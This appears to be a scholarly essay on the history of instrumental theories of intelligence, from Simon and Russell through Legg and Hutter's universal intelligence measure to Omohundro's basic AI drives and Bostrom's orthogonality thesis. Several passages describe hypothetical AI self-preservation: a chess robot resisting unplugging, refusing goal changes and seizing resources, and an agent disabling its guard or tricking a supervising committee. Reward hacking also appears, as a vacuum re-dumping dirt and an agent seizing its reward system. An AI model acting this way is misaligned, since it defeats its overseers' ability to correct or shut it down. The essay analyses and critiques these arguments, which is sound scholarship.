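Russell and Subramanian credit Simon with pointing out that real economic agents have limited time and limited ability to deliberate. They also quote his 1976 remark that the global problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs". They disagree with him about satisficing, which in their view helped to describe how people and organisations behave but produced "no general prescriptive framework" for designing agents. One could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, as Simon did for his house seller, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

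Their own proofs nevertheless use satisficing. They describe a program that runs successively longer procedures, so that it has some answer ready whenever time runs out. When delay has a known cost, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. They give it an "aspiration level", Simon's term, and it stops at the first answer that reaches this level. Simon's seller adjusted his price by experience, whereas here the designer calculates the level in advance from the optimal program for the task.

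This theory concerns means. The designers choose the value function that determines which program is best, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. The goal can therefore be just the standard by which engineers compare machines, whereas in GPS it was a structure of symbols inside the machine. Russell and Subramanian's first claim in the 1995 paper was that a bounded-optimal system is desirable in reality. They thought this "unlikely to be controversial", but Russell later attacked the assumption behind it.

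### The textbook agent

Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, became the field's standard textbook and taught AI as the study of rational agents. An agent receives percepts and acts. A rational agent chooses the action it expects to score highest on a performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. Russell and Norvig preferred this definition to ones based on imitating human thought or following the laws of logic, partly because it is more general and partly because engineers can work with it mathematically.

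They kept goals as a simpler case. A goal only divides states into those that achieve it and those that do not, whereas a utility function lets an agent weigh speed against safety, or an unlikely prize against a likely one.

The designer chooses the performance measure, and Russell and Norvig warn that it is easy to choose badly. A vacuum cleaner that scores points for each load of dirt it collects could clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again, and it would still be perfectly rational by the book's definition. They advise designers to reward the result they want, a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they imagine will produce it. This is Wiener's warning on a small scale, presented as engineering advice.

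In reinforcement learning, the designer contributes only a reward, a number the agent receives after each action. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose in their standard textbook that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed this way. They also place the calculation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the agent's task and the agent should not be able to change it at will.

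### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed the instrumental view of intelligence as an equation. After surveying dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they proposed their own, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments.

The agent has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and describing it in words would require the agent to understand language, which Legg and Hutter did not want to assume. They therefore used reward to convey the goal, as an animal trainer does with treats. In their example, a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and gets a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent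 player notices and changes its guess.

Now suppose the game pays for wrong guesses instead. With fair coins, the player should always guess zero heads, or always two, and will collect a dollar three times out of four. The environment has given the player a different goal, but a good learner will discover this strategy too, with no change to its program.

The measure adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

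Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
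- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose only three environments existed, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.6 in each of the first two and nothing in the third would score 0.225. A specialist that earned a perfect 1 in the third and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment.

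The weights encode Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial that also fits the first four numbers gives 58, which would be wrong on an intelligence test.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the measure itself has the same problem. Legg and Veness worked on a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and said that deriving one from the definition was not straightforward.

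The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter conceded that K depends somewhat on which computer runs the programs, and that a different computer can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They hoped this would matter little for highly intelligent machines, but had no elegant solution. Waldo's objection to Simon's criterion of efficiency applies here too, because anyone who combines success at different tasks into one score must first rank the tasks.

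Legg and Hutter also quote Simon and Newell's 1976 description of intelligent behaviour. They accept its reference to the system's ends but reject its limits of speed and complexity as "either superfluous, or wrong". They say nobody would think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They therefore left Simon's limits out of their definition of intelligence, although Russell had made them part of his definition of a good agent. All three kept Simon's view that the standard of success comes from outside the agent's reasoning.

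In this test, goals are an input. E contains an environment for every goal that a computable reward can express, including trivial and horrible ones, and a goal's weight depends only on how simple its environment is to describe. An agent that found a game pointless and stopped playing would lose points. So would an agent with a final goal of its own, such as counting grains of sand, unless it collected rewards as a means to that end. Υ therefore measures how well an agent serves whatever goal a tester sets. It cannot settle whether high ability tends to change an agent's own goals, because it was not designed to detect such a change. AIXI does show that perfect skill in pursuing an arbitrary reward is mathematically possible, but we can conclude little from that about machines that have to run on real hardware.

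Legg and Hutter also acknowledge that treating rewards as coming from the universe is a simplification. A more accurate model would include a separate "goal system" that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. If the agent gained complete control over that system, it could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. The measure is meaningful only if the agent cannot change the goal.

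### Russell against fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell criticised what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and set it going. He found the same pattern in control theory, economics, statistics and operations research, and his own textbook had taught it to a generation of students. The model works as long as machines are weak or confined to narrow tasks. But a very capable machine with a slightly wrong objective would pursue it against our wishes, and might resist being switched off because it could not achieve the objective while off. The claim that Russell and Subramanian had thought uncontroversial now looked false, because a system with the wrong objective becomes less desirable as it gets better at optimising.

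Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its main evidence about them is human behaviour, including what people choose, say and object to.

Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept correction. In one of the book's examples, a robot called Robbie considers booking a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie believes the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60. If it books at once, the expected value is +10. If it first lets Harriet decide whether to switch it off, she will stop it in the 40% of cases where the booking would be bad for her, making the value 0. In the other 60%, the booking is worth 30 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Robbie does better by leaving the decision to her.

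The argument assumes that Harriet usually knows what is good for her and that Robbie remains uncertain about what the booking is worth. If Robbie expected her to make bad mistakes, it might do better by overruling her. If it knew the booking was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting, and if it were sure but wrong, it would have the same defect as a machine with a fixed objective.

This design keeps the instrumental view, because Robbie still chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Its designers give it a fixed final goal, to satisfy Harriet's preferences, and it revises only its beliefs about what she prefers. Robbie resembles an employee in Simon's theory of organisations, except that nobody has given it a complete list of the objectives it serves. Russell also keeps the old definition of intelligence, which measures how well a machine achieves its own objectives. He adds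 a separate standard for whether the machine is beneficial, based on how well it achieves human objectives.

The proposal keeps the instrumental view but moves the goal from the machine to the people it serves. This makes a large difference to safety, because the machine can discover and correct a mistake about the goal. The philosophical dispute changes little, since Robbie can learn that Harriet dislikes expensive hotels but has no procedure for concluding that she ought to want something else.

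Russell acknowledges that some people want others to suffer. He discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that nobody has a duty to help one person hurt another, and is inclined to give such preferences no weight. People's preferences also change, and a machine might try to replace those that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. Russell regards this as an open problem. A designer who tells Robbie to ignore sadistic wishes, or not to manipulate Harriet into having simpler tastes, has made a judgement about ends that cannot be derived from calculating expected utility.

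## From expected benevolence to expected danger, 1965 to 2010

Russell's 2019 warning that a machine might resist being switched off resembles an argument Steve Omohundro made in 2008. Earlier writers on very intelligent machines were less certain of danger, and one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first expected such machines to be good.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip people once they began to think, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes the remark in a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how this might happen in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). A good enough machine could design a better one, he wrote,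 and progress would then explode. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted this passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's forecast that the machine would probably exist before 2000.

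Good's definition covers only ability, so a machine could meet it without being docile. Good was still not a pessimist, and wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use. Even if people gave the first machine the aim of serving them, later machines would get their aims from the machines that designed them.

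### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came across these ideas as a teenager in 1996, through one of Vinge's books. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, a 2008 post, he recalls someone asking how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He took this for denial. He reasoned that he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In the dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had.) The chimpanzee example shows that ethics takes some intelligence, but not that more intelligence guarantees ethics, since a swindler can also understand the prisoner's dilemma.

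Yudkowsky's posts from the time confirm the belief. In December 1996, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, he told a mailing list that he could not work out the meaning of life and had therefore adopted an interim one, which was to create a superintelligence that could. He thought that a "Power", his word for a superintelligence, would also find this reasoning valid, and that the Power would be ethical if such reasoning could override its built-in goals. He therefore warned that building in laws of robotics might backfire. Unlike Good, who had wanted people to give machines an aim, Yudkowsky feared that a built-in aim would get in the way of the right one.

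Someone replying in the same thread asked why Yudkowsky assumed that a Power would be ethical once it found the meaning of life, when he did not know what that meaning was. Yudkowsky had also written that if human lives had no objective meaning, he would not, ethically speaking, care if machines ground people up for spare atoms, and his correspondent answered, "I care."

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructs from memory in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It assumed an even chance that life has a meaning. If life has a meaning, building a superintelligence to discover it is worth 10 and not building one is worth 4. If life has none, both options are worth 0. The expected utilities are 5 and 2, so building is the better choice, just as it would be if life certainly had a meaning. He concluded that he could ignore the possibility that it had none. He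 therefore took any claim that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity to mean either that doing so was right or that nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument leaves out a third possibility, that wiping out humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway. Yudkowsky missed this because he thought any mind that worked out what it should do would be compelled to do it. In effect, he combined moral realism with a strong form of motivational internalism covering every possible mind. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes the flaw as equating "universally compelling argument" with "right" without justification.

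He also answered the point, which Simon had made too, that one "should" can come only from another "should." He thought similar reasoning would show that a cause can come only from another cause, and therefore that nothing exists. He decided that the origin of "should" was too hard a problem for humans and needed a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky began to expect danger before he gave up this view. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since "simple efficiency may require it". He still wanted to build them, and wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the relevant probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

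In about 2002, while writing a science-fiction story, Yudkowsky came up with the argument that finally changed his mind. The story, he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), involved a physical effect that restricted which outcomes could happen, without thinking or evolving. He already had two other examples of things that steer events towards unlikely results, natural selection and human intelligence. From these three examples he generalised to what he called an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An intelligent process of this kind has a model that links actions to outcomes, and a utility function over those outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the future towards a different outcome, even a pointless one.

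He had long known definitions of intelligence as achieving goals, like Newell and Simon's, but they had not persuaded him. The word "goal" made him picture someone who wants things and might wonder whether some goals are better than others, or realise that the programmers had meant something else. Neither thought seemed to apply to a process that merely narrows the future to certain outcomes. The documented influence here is decision theory, which supplied the utility function. The account credits the story for the insight and does not mention Simon or Newell.

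An AI built to Yudkowsky's 1997 design would have had no final goal at first, only the aim of preparing for one. He later concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

His argument shows that a machine with this structure has no internal check on its utility function, but not that every capable mind must have this structure. A reader called Roko objected in the comments that his own mind didn't work that way, and that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds become utility maximisers.

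### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement leads systems to converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. He gave a ten-minute version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2009), he calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He adds that he does not care what the goal is, or whether the system's builders used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

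Omohundro's argument begins with circular preferences. Suppose a woman prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She is in Chicago, and a travel agent offers to move her to New York for $50. She accepts, then pays $50 to go on to Memphis and another $50 to return to Chicago. She now has $150 less, and the agent can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Omohundro argues that competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a machine that can inspect its own design will try to remove every weakness it can find, if the repair takes few enough resources. He concludes that it will become a rational economic agent, one that maximises expected utility.

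The woman can escape the pump by reversing any one of her three preferences. Her favourite city will then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which preference she reverses, and the argument gives no reason to choose one city over another. Pressure to be consistent can therefore change what an agent wants without pushing different agents towards the same final goal.

The money-pump argument is also weaker than Omohundro suggests, because the woman with circular preferences could refuse the third ticket. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker. Simon's job applicant, who cannot rank sunshine against prestige, has no single utility function either. But his preferences are not circular, and he can avoid the money pump by never accepting a job that is worse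 than one he has already given up.

Once a machine does maximise expected utility, the rest follows quickly. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. Suppose that it expects to win 1,000 more games if nobody interferes, and that it faces three separate decisions:

| Decision | Wins if it does nothing | Wins if it acts |
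|---|---|---|
| Its owner has a 0.3 chance of unplugging it, and it could spend the time of 50 wins preventing this | 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 | 1,000 − 50 = 950 |
| Its owner wants to make it value checkers too, which would halve its chess, and it could refuse | 500 | 1,000 |
| It could spend the time of 100 wins obtaining computers that would bring 300 more | 1,000 | 1,000 + 300 − 100 = 1,200 |

The robot protects itself in the first case, its goal in the second and its access to resources in the third, and it doesn't need to fear death or value computers for their own sake to do so. In the second case, it has to judge the change by its present utility function, which gives no credit for checkers, even though it might be just as successful by its new standard afterward, winning 500 games of each kind. This suggests an answer to the question Good left open, since a machine that designs its successor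 has a reason to pass on its own goal, whether or not that goal was the right one.

Omohundro adds that the robot might rob banks or kill an owner who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function gives no negative weight to theft or murder. He calls such tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do so.

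An agent that normally protects its goals sometimes has reason to change them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, with the example of an agent that visibly gives itself a taste for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, because this may deter attackers. Omohundro also imagines a defeated system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction, as long as it can keep some of its old ones. In both cases, the change serves the agent's present goals. Bostrom gives the more ordinary example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not like children now.

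### Maximisers and satisficers

A chess robot that satisficed like Simon's house seller would reason differently from Omohundro's. Suppose it accepts any plan that gives it at least a 0.6 chance of winning its next game. If the first plan it considers is to play normally, and this gives it a 0.65 chance, it plays. It has no reason to rob a bank to raise its chance to 0.9. Newell's principle of rationality contains no notion of "best" either. Omohundro's predictions therefore assume both that intelligence is skill at choosing means and that an agent maximises. The second assumption came from the economics that Simon had rejected.

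But satisficing does not make the robot safe. The robot judges a plan only by its chance of winning, so if it thinks of robbing the bank first, it will accept that plan. And if its owner puts his hand on the plug and that lowers its chance of winning below 0.6, it will start looking for ways to stop him.

A designer might instead keep the maximiser and give it a modest goal. Bostrom replies with the case of an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. If it has made them and is 99% sure that it counted correctly, a recount would make it 99.9% sure, and another 99.99%. Each gain is a tenth of the one before, but none is zero, so an agent with no other goal would keep checking forever and keep acquiring resources to check with.

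Bostrom adds the condition that this must have no relevant downside for the agent. If every recount used up 0.001 of the agent's utility, the first would be worthwhile because it gains 0.009, but the second would gain only 0.0009, so the agent would stop. Bostrom thinks such losses would become very small for an agent with advanced technology, because a single self-copying space probe could gather resources indefinitely. His reply shows that a modest goal does not reliably restrain a maximiser, though it does not affect a satisficer that accepts 99% and stops.

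Commenters on Yudkowsky's post found another weakness in the word "maximiser". Roko offered a tiny program that switches between two states forever as an example of something that maximises nothing. Another reader suggested a utility function that gives 1 to alternating and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that in this sense every agent is trivially a maximiser. For example, a robot that sits still while its owner unplugs it maximises a utility function that rewards sitting still. Omohundro's predictions therefore require utility functions that reward results in the world, such as games won, and the theorem alone does not show that machines will have them.

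### Could benevolence be a useful means?

If so many goals call for the same means, kindness to people might be one of those means. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people better: it might find good behaviour useful, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately arrange for it.

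Benevolence can be self-interested, as when a shopkeeper gives honest change because his customers would otherwise leave. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises Fox's view that such benevolence depends on other people's power to monitor, punish and reward, which they might not have over a superintelligence. Omohundro wants machines to have cooperative goals, but he also wants laws to restrain them as laws restrain human sociopaths, and those laws would face the same problem.

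A lasting disposition would survive the loss of that power. Bostrom describes how an agent might acquire one if potential partners do not trust it: it could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them verify the change. This would work only if the partners could inspect its goals and the agent needed their trust at the time.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-seeking agent, is a useful test case for the third possibility. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, cites it as a theoretical superintelligent agent that could have essentially arbitrary goals. AIXI could learn a great deal about human suffering and about what people consider right, and would use all of it to collect reward. This counts against the idea that knowledge must produce benevolence in every possible agent. But AIXI seeks only its reward signal and does not straightforwardly want anything in the outside world, whether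 paperclips or human welfare, so it is a better example of indifference to people than of devotion to a strange cause.

### Instrumental convergence since 2012

Bostrom gave Omohundro's idea its current name, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and survival. It is easy to confuse with value convergence, the claim that intelligent agents tend towards similar final goals. Two machines may both want electricity, one to play chess and the other to calculate digits of pi. Their final goals still differ, and their shared need for electricity may bring them into conflict. Bostrom also allows for exceptions, such as an agent that arrives after its rivals have taken everything.

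The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating its utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. For example, an agent might have to choose between keeping outcomes A and B open and settling for C. If all rankings of the three are equally likely, its favourite is A or B two times out of three, so keeping more options open is better for most goals.

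But real choices are often like that between a fortune and a laboratory, where nobody can say which would give an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every set of options. He finds instrumental convergence more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. He also calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption, and doubts the argument that exploitation or training would force every capable agent to satisfy it.

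Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the inference from what would help an agent to what it will do. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which a prediction of catastrophe requires. A machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has a flawed goal, but that flaw gives it no reason to take over the world.

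Omohundro could accept the example of the bank, since he said from the start that other goals can counteract a drive. He and Thorstad disagree about how likely the machines people build are to have such goals and to hold them strongly enough. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to give everyone tumours for research when he asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer in a conversation, but it is weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with real power. Still, the model is a better starting point than a chess robot whose utility function mentions only chess, because its training included a vast amount of human writing. Thorstad's argument does not depend on value convergence, since machines could pick up human scruples from that training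 even if intelligence alone would never produce them.

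## The orthogonality thesis, 2012 to 2014

Omohundro asked what a capable machine would do with whatever goal it had. Bostrom also asked which goals such a machine could have, and he answered in a May 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes" along which possible agents can vary freely. He restates this as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal".

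Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. One of his examples of a goal is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the thesis is right, a machine with little intelligence could have that goal, and so could one more intelligent than any living physicist. The graph is only an illustration, since goals have no natural order from low to high.

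Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning" or, as he later puts it, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think it includes having sensible aims. Derek Parfit, for example, argued that it would be irrational not to care about pain whenever it falls on a future Tuesday. Bostrom takes no side on this, but replies that such an agent might still be extremely good at getting what it wants, and that this skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

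He adds four qualifications:

- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex goals. A thermostat cannot want a fair tax system.
- An agent has a goal only if the goal plays a part in its decisions, which may take some processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
- The thesis is about logical possibility. Giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or a goal that respects people, might still be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

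The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, asked whether high intelligence might exclude some goals, as low intelligence does. Limits on memory and processing power wouldn't explain such an exclusion, because a more intelligent agent would normally have more of both. The claim that great intelligence rules out a goal such as counting sand therefore needs a different explanation.

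### The argument step by step

Bostrom starts by arguing against imagining machines as people. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different but are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant bug would too. An AI could be even stranger than an alien, which would have evolved and so would probably care about things like food and injury.

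This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will want what people want. It doesn't show that a machine could want any particular thing, such as a complete count of the sand on Boracay. For that, Bostrom relies on a short argument:

1. Intelligence is skill at finding means to ends.
2. An intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal.
3. So, apart from the exceptions above, every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal describes a possible agent.

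The opening step is a definition. The claim about search is true of programs like GPS, which would look for a way to reach whatever formula somebody typed in. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because being able to search on behalf of any goal is different from being able to keep any goal. A machine might learn something on the way to superintelligence that made it give up counting sand. Danaher notes that Bostrom gives no formal defence of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, and instead answers objections to it. The main objection, in a shortened form of Danaher's reconstruction, is this:

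1. More intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

The Humean theory of motivation implies that accurate moral beliefs do not motivate anyone who lacks a suitable desire. This supports Bostrom's thesis, but he does not want to depend on a disputed theory, so he describes three ways his thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own.

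### If Hume was wrong about motivation

An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. A man may sincerely believe that he ought to give his savings to famine relief, and feel some pull towards giving, but buy a boat instead. Danaher doubts that other desires could always override a moral belief, because he thinks such a belief would provide a decisive reason to act. But motivational internalism requires only that a moral judgement provide some motivation. Anyone who holds the stronger view has to say that the man does not really believe he ought to give.

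In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, one reader argued that this reply drew too fine a distinction, because if stronger desires can always defeat motivating beliefs, the Humean theory is close enough to true that its falsity doesn't matter. The distinction could matter to a designer, though, because if a machine were even weakly motivated to do what it judged right, the designer could try to strengthen that motivation.

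Bostrom next suggests that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent and never acquire the motivating beliefs. It might plan perfectly but lack some faculty that full moral understanding requires. Danaher objected in 2012 that accurate beliefs seem to be part of intelligence. He was more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), which discusses the nearly identical arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. There he compared the suggestion with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution selects for survival, and so need not produce minds with true beliefs. Similarly, a machine may need true beliefs only where they help it achieve its goals. The sand counter has to know about tides. It may also have to know which acts people call wrong, so that it can predict when they will interfere, but it can know that people call theft wrong without believing that theft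 is wrong.

Certainty either way seems unwarranted to me, because if there are moral truths, a good general reasoner might find them as hard to miss as elementary arithmetic.

Finally, Bostrom suggests that someone might build a mind so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires. He calls it an "optimization process", the term Yudkowsky had used to explain his own change of mind. Danaher rightly complains that the passage ends by supposing that builders could make such a system pursue any given goal, which is "little more than a restatement" of the thesis. It is also hard to say what would count as such a mind, since a system that predicted the tides well would have to contain something that worked much like a belief about tides.

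Bostrom mentions these possibilities without establishing any of them, but they show that refuting the Humean theory would not be enough to refute his thesis. An opponent would also have to show that high intelligence leads to true moral beliefs and that these beliefs override every competing desire.

### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a longer defence in 2013. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". For instance, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay efficient if it succeeds. He also excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time it checks them. He defends the claim that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of manageable complexity and do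 not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

Armstrong prefers the term "efficiency" to "intelligence". One of his definitions is "the ability to effectively solve problems given limited knowledge and resources", which sounds like Simon's bounded rationality.

Armstrong also sets aside the debate about moral realism, because philosophers disagree about it and no experiment can currently settle it. He asks instead which goals people could program into an AI. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently.

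Stuart Armstrong begins his argument for the orthogonality thesis with ideal agents such as AIXI, which pursues whatever reward someone connects it to. AIXI cannot exist, so he imagines asking a similar agent, with all its impossible resources, to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent can succeed, such an AI is possible even though the agent is not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore claim that, for some goal, the agent would fail. They must also claim that a human society would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed, and that no training by reward or course of evolution could produce a highly capable mind with that goal.

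Armstrong calls these claims extraordinarily strong and says they all follow from the claim that no efficient real-world algorithm with the goal can exist. Someone who already believed this would expect the ideal designer to fail, so the list shows how much denying the thesis commits one to, but doesn't refute the denial. The list is most persuasive when applied to a specific goal. For example, it is hard to believe that no engineer, however skilled, could build a clever machine whose goal was to count sand.

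Armstrong then turns to machines about as capable as people. If the design has a separate utility function, the thesis is trivially true, because a programmer can replace one function with another. He concentrates on designs without one, such as many neural networks. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person's brain would presumably keep that person's goals. Engineers could extend this range by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could take the mind of a dedicated charity worker and replace the goal of "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips".

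His most inventive proposal starts from the example of a man with a gun to his head, who will do almost anything the gunman wants. An engineer could build both roles into a single AI. The worker would be a human-level mind that cares above all about its own survival, and the guard would be a simple program that counts paperclips and erases the worker if there are too few. The combined system would pursue paperclips even though the worker doesn't care about them. As long as the guard stayed in control, the effect on people nearby would be much the same as if the worker did care. But a much cleverer worker would have strong reason to disable the guard, so the design is poor evidence about machines far above human ability.

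Armstrong thinks his thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that creates it might be able to produce only machines with certain goals. He distinguishes incompleteness, where no superintelligence that people design could have goals from certain large categories, from convergence, where every such superintelligence would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis, but the dispute is often about convergence.

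He argues against convergence by pointing out that some designers would try to prevent it. A gang of thieves who knew that superintelligent machines tended to become honest would do all they could to keep theirs dishonest, and convergence would occur only if such efforts failed.

He also appeals to oracles, AIs that answer questions about the world. Suppose a human-level machine wants paperclips and has three plans for a factory. It asks a superintelligent oracle how many paperclips each plan would produce. The oracle answers 2 million, 5 million and 3 million, so the machine chooses the second plan. Together, the two machines plan with superhuman skill for a goal that the oracle need not share. So if no superintelligence could have that goal, nobody could build such an oracle.

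This argument is strong if engineers can separate superhuman foresight from motives. It fails if the only workable way to create a superintelligence is, for example, to enhance the minds of particular people, who might refuse to answer some questions. Armstrong also proposes having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, but concedes that a vastly superhuman one could trick any committee. He concludes that convergence is very unlikely and that his case against incompleteness is weaker. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build.

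### Possible, easy or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. Applied to a superintelligence that wants only to count sand, they are:

| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Such a mind could exist | An argument that the goal and the ability are incompatible |
| No added difficulty | Wanting to count sand doesn't make the mind harder to design or worse at planning | Evidence that such a mind would need special defects or extra computing power |
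| Likelihood | The superintelligences people build will probably have goals like this | Evidence that the methods people use tend to produce other goals |

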